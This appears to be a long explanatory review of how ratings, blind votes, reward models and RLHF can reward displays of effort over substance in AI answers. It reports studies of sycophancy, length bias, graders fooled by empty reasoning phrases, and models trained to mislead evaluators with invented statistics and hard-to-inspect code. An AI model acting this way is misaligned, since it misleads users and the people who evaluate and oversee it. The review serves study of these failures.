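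People visit an arena partly to test models, so the researchers looked for the same effect in WildChat, a dataset of chats that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. WildChat has no ratings, but it shows whether a user sent another message. The analysis covered 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, and users continued after 39% of them. To avoid confusing the effects of busy hours with those of different kinds of users, the researchers compared models used in the same hour.

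Slower replies again made users less likely to continue. By the congestion estimate, stretching a typical reply from 6 seconds to 13 would lower the chance of continuing by a little over one percentage point. But the effect came mainly from GPT-3.5 models and from later replies in a conversation. For GPT-4-class models, the same method estimated a small increase that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that waiting drives people away is therefore weaker for more capable models, whose users may be more willing to wait.

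The lost messages are also hard to value. People stop asking when they are annoyed, but also when they have what they need. When congestion causes the delay, the second reason is less likely to explain the difference, since a busy server doesn't give better answers. We still don't know whether the dropped questions were worth asking.

### What each metric would favor

The three kinds of metric respond differently to the same changes:

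| Change | Ratings | Blind votes | Further prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word after 9 seconds instead of 2 | Thoughtfulness up 0.33 and usefulness up 0.25 on a seven-point scale, trust unchanged | Not tested | No detectable change |
| Whole answer at once instead of streaming | Fewer thumbs-up and more thumbs-down | 25.8 points less likely to win | No detectable change |
| Streamed answer takes twice as long | Slightly fewer thumbs-up and more thumbs-down | No detectable change | 1.3 points fewer visitors ask a second question |

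A team that optimized its product for thoughtfulness ratings would have a reason to delay its fastest replies by a few seconds. If it optimized for follow-up questions instead, it would try to remove that delay. If it optimized for blind votes, it would have a reason to stream every answer but little reason to shorten the wait, because a delay that slows both answers can't change which one wins, even if it makes the visitor leave.

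Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants and similar tools might pace their replies even when the model could respond faster, but *Worth the Wait?* concludes that its results do not support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful. The disagreement is partly about which measure to improve. A 7-second pause might raise thoughtfulness ratings by a third of a point, while the WildChat estimate implies that users would send about one fewer follow-up message for every hundred replies delayed that long.

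On compar:IA, slower answers had no reliable effect on whether visitors came back within a week. A company that judged a pause by weekly returns could therefore keep it because it improved ratings, without noticing that its users were asking fewer questions.

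## Does visible reasoning earn trust it does not deserve?

Visible reasoning sometimes earns trust it does not deserve, though the evidence is more mixed than some researchers suggest. People who see an AI's reasoning usually accept more of its right answers. They accept more of its wrong answers in some experiments and fewer in others. The difference probably depends on whether the reasoning contains anything they can check.

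Unlike a pause, reasoning text gives users something to check, but it may only sound convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that DeepSeek's R1 model shows its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what looks like a summary. Some chatbots display a short "thinking" statement that describes their aims but contains no reasoning about the question. Chatbots also justify their answers, and they may write the justification after settling on the answer.

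### Statements of good intentions

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested short "thinking" statements on 234 people, who each asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before each reply, one group saw a pane for five seconds in which the chatbot promised empathy, another saw one promising expert, evidence-based guidance, and a third saw no pane. The chatbot wrote its advice from the same instructions for all three groups.

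The promise of empathy raised the chatbot's average warmth rating from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7 and its empathy score from 46 to 56 out of 100. The promise of expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither promise significantly changed ratings of competence or respect. People who saw a pane were somewhat keener to use the chatbot again, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

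The evidence about effort is weaker because participants didn't rate it on a scale. It comes from written comments, which can't show how common these impressions were. One person who saw no pane complained that the AI had put in "minimal effort", while one who saw the promise of expertise felt that the chatbot "was working for me". The person who complained was also objecting to thin advice and could not have known that other people saw a pane. Showing effort could also backfire. One participant who expected a strategic, personalized reply was disappointed that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

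The panes also added a five-second wait, so comparing them with the group that saw no pane can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the pause. But the wait was the same for both promises, and people still rated the chatbot that promised empathy as more emotionally responsive (49 out of 100, compared with 39), even though it had only announced its empathy.

### How many wrong answers people accept

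Unlike a promise of expertise, a full trace might help people judge an answer. Palod and colleagues tested this by giving each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which R1 had answered correctly and four incorrectly. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

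There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the question and the answer, while the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a one-sided justification, written by a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
- arguments both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

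False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The paper says that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust. In its results, however, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 42% among those who saw the trace.

This doesn't mean that the trace helped people catch errors. False trust also falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. The paper's figures for precision and recall allow a separate calculation. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong,

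Share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With the answer alone, people accepted about 53% of wrong answers (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533). The same calculation gives 55% with the trace, 58% with the one-sided justification and 47% with the arguments on both sides. The trace raised the share of right answers accepted from 61% to 76% but had almost no effect on the share of wrong answers accepted.

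A direct count elsewhere in the paper differs by a point or two:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 47% | Not asked |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 42% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% | 64% |
| One-sided justification | 74% | 58% | 44% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 72% |

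Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support either conclusion. People who saw the answer alone accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21 points both for people who saw the trace and for people who saw both sides. Each of these two groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 53% for the answer alone.

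People who read the reasoning trace rejected fewer right answers, while people who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong ones. Someone checking a drug dose would probably prefer to see both sides, because accepting a wrong dose is worse than questioning a right one.

All of these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. By a rough calculation, the trace's 15-point gain on right answers has a margin of error of about 13 points, and its effect on wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise. The real margins are probably wider because each person's eight judgments are not independent.

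Palod and colleagues never compare people who saw the trace with people who saw only the answer. Their regressions compare every group with the people who saw both sides. Relative to that group, people who saw a one-sided justification had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017), while the trace made no significant difference. The evidence against one-sided justifications is therefore stronger than the evidence against the trace, although a simpler comparison of the percentages is still compatible with no effect.

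We also don't know why seeing both sides helped. In the example printed in the paper, the answer is right, and the argument against it mostly lists mistakes a solver might have made. Some of the benefit may come simply from being reminded that the answer could be wrong.

### Persuasive traces and puzzling ones

The results for traces that people liked are consistent with the worry about persuasion. After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The paper's percentages imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between them. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

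People gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion. An unsatisfying trace might still be useful as a warning. R1's traces include second thoughts and repeated checks, which a reader may take as signs that the model had difficulty. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of tools for displaying traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing such hesitations. A summary could remove that warning by making the reasoning look tidier. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with the trace and 15 with the summary, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

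The helpfulness ratings would mislead a company deciding what to show users. The one-sided justification scored highest, at 83%, but also led people to accept the most wrong answers. People credited it with showing how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it afterwards. The full trace, the only text R1 produced while working out the answer, got the lowest rating.

Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, seeing the trace was associated with more accurate judgments of the answers, at 59% correct compared with 47% for those who saw the answer alone. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, the trace was associated with less accurate judgments, at 64% compared with 80%. These subgroups are small, so the pattern may not hold up.

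### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, which explains why participants who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

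| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of the justification (right / wrong, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.5 / 3.9 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 6.0 / 5.4 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They also roughly doubled people's ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, with about the same increase for wrong answers as for right ones. A company that collected those ratings would learn that people like explanations, but not which explanations were correct.

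People were also less likely to question an answer that came with an explanation. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it gave an explanation, 28% did, although a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Sources worked better because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. That difference may simply be because careful people clicked more often. The links were also real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more credible.

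Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference could come from those particular questions.

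When an assistant is reliable, persuasive explanations can improve decisions on average by leading people to accept more of its answers, though they also make the remaining errors harder to catch. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had still reacted to each kind of answer in the same way, adding explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because the additional right answers they accepted would have outnumbered the additional errors.

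### Missing steps and confident wording

A reader who tries to check a model's reasoning can still miss its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short scenario and a model's reasoning about whether someone's conduct was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by deleting an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

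Readers reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact cases. A missing step leaves no text to object to, and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning from six models.

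Trust depended heavily on whether people agreed with the conclusion. Intact reasoning got an average trust rating of 1.97 out of 7 when its verdict was the opposite of the benchmark's human labels. Reasoning with a contradiction in it got 3.10 when its verdict matched the labels. People also reported errors in 27% of the intact cases when the verdict didn't match the labels, and in 4% when it did. So some of the reported errors were disagreements with the verdict.

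Park and colleagues also varied the wording, using phrases such as "without doubt" in some versions and words such as "perhaps" in others. People reported errors 41% of the time with confident wording, 47% with the original wording and 50% with cautious wording. Yet trust averaged 2.70 with both the confident and the original wording. A company relying on trust surveys would have had no reason to prefer the confident version, but it also would not have learned from the surveys that readers were checking that version less carefully.

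### Reasoning that readers can check

Explanations can also help people reject wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it in 62.5% of cases when it was right and recovered from the error in 27.5% of cases when it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

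The kind of question may explain why these results differ from Kim and colleagues'. An LSAT question contains the argument or passage it asks about, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text. Theta's explanations were about outside facts, which most participants couldn't check without opening a source.

Readers don't seem to benefit from treating a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people to identify which steps influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a reader can still check a calculation or quotation in the trace without knowing whether it influenced the model.

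Visible reasoning helps most when readers can compare it with something, such as the question itself, a source they open or an argument for the opposite answer. When they can't check the answer, a fluent argument for one side mainly makes them more willing to agree. This effect isn't universal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they thought they relied on the AI.

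Helping people check an answer may also lower their trust in a product. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer. In a test, 26 people reported less trust in the AI with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the answers did not detectably change. A team choosing between the two by trust score would have rejected the interface that showed the evidence.

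## How does optimization turn a small bias into a habit?

Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, along with anything those answers tend to contain. Even if raters only slightly prefer answers that look careful, training can make looking careful the norm. Whether real care becomes common too depends mostly on whether raters can detect it.

Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their main theorem covers any measurable property of an answer, including whether it contains a list of checks. But they did not study displays of effort, so applying their result to them is an inference. The theorem describes what happens if the reward favors a display, and does not establish that the reward favors it.

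### From votes to a reward

Reversing the Bradley–Terry formula turns votes into the reward model's scores, r:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and ln is the natural logarithm. If raters choose the answer with a display of effort 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal, the display adds a bonus of ln(62/38), or about 0.5 points.

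Answers are rarely equal in every other way, so Shapira and colleagues average the right-hand side of the formula over every pairing of an answer that has the behavior with one that lacks it. When the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups of answers. Even when the fit is imperfect, a large enough average predicts which group will score higher.

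### From a reward to a habit

RLHF penalizes a language model for moving too far from its starting point, the base model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. The base model gives that answer with probability π_base(y | x), and the trained model with probability π_β(y | x). The reward model's score is r(x, y), and β is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weaker. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

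Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, at a rate set by β. A one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 4.

Now let g equal 1 if an answer has a display and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the display's share = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, calculated over the base model's answers before any training. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a behavior more common exactly when the base model's answers with that behavior have higher weights, on average, than its other answers. This holds whether the behavior caused the high scores or merely accompanied them.

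When developers instead show the highest-scoring of N drafts, known as *best-of-N* selection, the result is

change in the display's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than this one. With four drafts, an answer that outscores 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely to appear (4 × 0.9³), while a middling answer becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³).

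Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. Choosing from more drafts increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others, as predicted.

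The test is better evidence for the mechanism than for the 30 to 40% figure. The researchers got the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a warmer or more confident style. The reward models also had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies may use much larger ones.

Meta's training on heart reactions shows the same process with real users. Han and colleagues report that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. As they increased the weight on hearts, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%.

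### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of the base model's answers end with a list of checks, and the list earns the 0.5-point bonus calculated above. After training, its share is

0.2 × e^(0.5β) / (0.2 × e^(0.5β) + 0.8)

The list appears in 29% of answers at β = 1 and 65% at β = 4. Raters preferred the list by only 62 to 38, yet strong training puts it in most answers.

Suppose 5% of the base model's answers contain real checking, and these answers are no more likely than others to include the list. If raters barely notice the checking, it might add 0.1 points, so they choose the checked answer 52 or 53 times in a hundred. If they detect it well, it might add 1.5 points, so they choose the checked answer 82 times in a hundred.

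| Feature of the answer | Base model | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of checks (bonus 0.5) | 20% | 29% | 65% |
| Real checking, barely detected (bonus 0.1) | 5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Real checking, well detected (bonus 1.5) | 5% | 19% | about 95% |

The list of checks becomes equally common whether or not raters can detect real checking, but their ability to detect it affects how often the model lists checks without having made any. The base model does this in 19% of answers. At β = 4, the share rises to 60% if raters barely detect checking and falls to 3% if they detect it well.

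Even in the bad case, real checking becomes slightly more common. The trained model is much showier than the base model and a little more careful, so its performance hasn't worsened and this is not yet reward hacking. Checking declines only if it lowers the model's reward. Suppose the developers also penalize slow answers, and checking loses 0.4 points. If raters barely detect the checking, its net score is −0.3, and it falls from 5% of answers to under 2% at β = 4. The list takes almost no time to write, so it still reaches 65%.

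The example pessimistically assumes that the list and the checking are unrelated. If all the checked answers include the list instead, a quarter of the lists are honest to begin with. Without the penalty for slowness, checking then rises to 22% at β = 4, even though raters barely detect it, because training favors answers with the list and these include all the checked ones. A bias toward displays does less harm when the base model's displays are mostly honest.

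Best-of-N selection amplifies the bias less than training does in this example. In the formula for training, other influences on the score cancel out if they are unrelated to the list. In best-of-N selection, they can easily outweigh the list's half-point bonus. If their combined effect on each draft's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, choosing the best of four drafts raises the share of responses with the list from 20% to 29%, and choosing the best of sixteen raises it to 37%.

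### Which displays each route can favor

Optimization can favor a display only if the display affects the score, so each feedback route favors different ones.

| Feedback route | Displays it can favor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that reads text | Length, lists, careful wording, claims of having checked | Pauses, progress messages, streaming |
| A/B test of a product | Pauses, progress messages, reasoning panels, streaming | Anything the two versions share |
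| Blind-vote leaderboard | Streaming, length, bold text, headings | A delay that slows both answers |
| Automated grader | Persuasive reports of work, phrases that sound like reasoning | Anything that appears only on the user's screen |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes several features that models trained on preferences can overvalue, including length, lists, unnecessary jargon, and broad statements that cover many aspects of a question superficially. An answer with all of these would look thorough to someone who skimmed it.

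A reward model may still learn indirectly from the wait before an answer. If users like answers that take a while, and long answers take longer, their ratings will favor long answers. The reward model's input includes the length but not the wait, so it learns to score longer answers higher.

An A/B test resembles best-of-N selection, but it compares versions of a product instead of drafts. LangChain, a software supplier, reports in its case study *An AI answer engine that lets you handle complex query searches* that the AI search company Perplexity used such tests to compare configurations that differed in speed and cost. Perplexity also found that users were more willing to wait when they could see intermediate progress, so it built a display that shows each step of the search plan as the system carries it out. LangChain gives no figures and doesn't say whether an A/B test produced that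 finding. As LangChain describes it, the display follows real work, but a test that counted only how many users stayed would favor a convincing animation just as much.

A model can gain on leaderboards from how its answers arrive, as with the streamed answers in *Worth the Wait?*, and from how they look. Termignon and colleagues warn that some compar:IA visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

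Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured how the appearance of text relates to about 127,000 votes on the same site, adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. Between otherwise equal answers, the advantage in bold text would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

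These differences are small, but adjusting for all the measured features of style moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places. A model's habits affect every vote it takes part in, so a slight advantage can add up to a large change in rank when many models have similar scores.

Part of that reshuffling has little to do with effort. Varied vocabulary was more strongly linked to winning than bold text or length. These links are correlations, so a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, and they recommend publishing both versions. A developer who wants to climb the unadjusted ranking would still have a reason to try more bold text.

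Automated graders can also reward the appearance of work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some AI graders accept phrases that merely announce reasoning. One training run collapsed until the model produced little else. Graders varied widely, though, and the newest ones tested mostly resisted. A grader that checks whether a flight reservation exists doesn't need to rely on a persuasive report of booking it.

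### When the bias does not grow

When an answer either has a behavior or lacks it, optimization shifts the behavior's share by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is its share in the base model. A display that appears in one answer in 10,000 would reach only about 0.07% at β = 4 with the same half-point bonus. Repeated training can raise the share further, because each round may start from the previous round's model. But optimization can't amplify a display that never appears. Likewise, if the base model never checks its answers, raters can't reward it for checking.

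Delays and computing costs can also limit displays of effort. OpenAI introduced a router, software that picks a model for each question, which sent more of its free users' questions to slow reasoning models. The company later withdrew it for these users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router also raised OpenAI's computing costs, so its withdrawal doesn't show how much the waiting alone mattered. But a company that tracks daily use has a reason to limit long pauses, even if some users rate the slower answers highly.

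The bias can also run the other way. If raters see through a display of effort and lower an answer's score by half a point, the share of answers with that display falls from 20% to about 3% at β = 4, by the same arithmetic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or padded. An older reward model favored verbose answers, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalized them. Developers therefore can't assume that every reward model prefers longer answers.

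Catching only the clumsiest displays may not help much. Suppose one display in ten is so obviously fake that it loses 99 times in 100 to an answer without a display, a penalty of 4.6 points. The other nine keep their half-point bonus. The average bonus is almost zero, even though answers with displays still win 56% of their comparisons. Very weak training would leave displays about as common as before. But at β = 4, displays would appear in 62% of answers, because training would eliminate the obvious fakes and multiply the convincing displays.

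Strong optimization can also favor real quality. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which answers that agree with the user score fairly well, most corrections score poorly, and a few corrections score extremely well. Weak training increases agreement, but strong training increases correction because the few top-scoring corrections come to dominate. If a reward model gave very high scores to a few thoroughly checked answers, stronger optimization could likewise favor checking over display. The average bonus therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of strong training.

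*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models usually rely on several misleading features at once, so correcting one shifts optimization toward the others. In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues ensured their reward model had little preference for length, and reply length changed by at most 2%, but the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. A team that stops rewarding long answers could likewise end up with short ones with confident claims that everything was checked.

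These calculations describe an ideal that real training only approximates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same formula as a stand-in for training, applying the weights to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt without updating a model. A real training run has limited data and computing power, and the model may be unable to change one habit without changing others. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than for predicting that a particular display will reach 65%.

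## Has training on human approval produced more show than substance?

Training on human approval has made models write longer answers, and in early experiments the extra length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. The evidence for other displays of effort is much weaker. The best-known experiment has flaws that may explain its main result, and the best-documented failure in a real product involved flattery rather than a show of effort.

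### When longer answers looked better

Length is the easiest display of effort to measure in text. A longer answer can look like more work, but it can also contain more information, so longer answers aren't a fault in themselves. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of RLHF's benefit depended on length. They trained versions of Llama-7B, a small model, on three sets of preference data: human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), votes on answers at the technical forum Stack Exchange, and artificially generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

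"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" compared answers of similar length from before and after training. If training had improved the content, the reward should have risen within each length group. On the WebGPT dataset, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

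An answer scores 1 if it matches the target length and less if it is longer or shorter. Language models, instead of human judges, compared the models produced by both kinds of training with the same model before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the preference data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
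| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. Each test used 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The judges did not simply like long answers. Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and picked the longest, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the base model prevented repetitive padding and encouraged more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the length-trained model wrote longer answers but won less often. The result therefore mainly shows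 that training on the reward models achieved little that a length target couldn't.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is probably too low, because ordinary RLHF lengthened the answers so much that few were comparable with the earlier ones. In a run with a stronger penalty, the lengths changed less, and about 15% of the gain was unrelated to length.

The WebGPT data also show the amplification described in the previous section. People preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet answers more than doubled in length after training. The reward models made low-confidence predictions for most pairs, and their high-confidence predictions tended to favor the longer answer even when they were wrong.

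Balancing the data for length helped in one case. Training on balanced Stack Exchange pairs produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and they beat the answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, though, the reward model trained on balanced data learned almost nothing without the length cue and predicted people's choices only 53% of the time.

### The preference for length today

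In some widely used human data, people preferred longer replies only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analyzes about 160,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants. Preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. This may understate the preference on ordinary questions, since the better reply to a harmful request is sometimes a short refusal. The data also date from 2022, so they reflect what annotators thought of much earlier models. But in the more recent votes on compar:IA, longer answers also had only slightly better odds of winning.

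Newer reward models that penalize length can score a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on mathematics problems, using wrong answers that averaged 184 words and right answers in both a short version (171 words) and a wordy one (477 words). Several newer models picked the right answer less often when it was wordy. A language model trained on such scores could learn to leave out working that a reader needs.

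Language models that grade answers also vary in how they treat length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 88 to 100%. So even graders that favor longer answers can recognize when the extra text is useful.

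Answers can also grow longer when no person has preferred length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which training used scores from a written rubric. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria that rewarded leaving something out showed no such link with length. Such a rubric can encourage long answers even if each criterion is sensible.

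Models' answers have been getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the data company DatologyAI, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Training on human approval may be one cause, but training against automatic checkers can also favor long reasoning when it leads to more correct answers.

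DatologyAI tried to separate useful length from padding in small models that answer questions about images. General wordiness did not improve accuracy. Long reasoning beat the company's own concise models in four of eight task groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one of eight at 4 billion. The company has an interest in that result because it promotes curated data as a way to make models concise. The pattern also may not hold for much larger models.

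### Convincing people of wrong answers

Training on human approval might make wrong answers harder to recognize. That would be worse than making answers longer, because readers can at least see length. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators on two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately on two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.

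In the second task, another small model wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a stand-in for how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

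The evaluators for the first task were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and answering questions. They had three minutes for each question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

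| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

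As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Some of what the question-answering model learned resembles a display of effort. It supported wrong answers with selective quotations and invented statistics, which make an argument look researched. One evaluator explained a mistaken verdict by writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also stopped making the self-contradictions that had previously exposed many of its wrong answers.

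Training won the programming model more approval without any visible show of effort, because its incorrect programs became harder to inspect. They had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but it was easier to read and its mistake was easier to find.

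### The failed replication

The study was limited by its small models and short time limits, and evaluators could only say how likely an answer was to be correct. Experts with more time might have caught more errors, though many users would spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report a more serious problem, which they found when they tried to build on the code. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it because it didn't see the passage. Training could still make the arguments more convincing.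 When they reran the original setup, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

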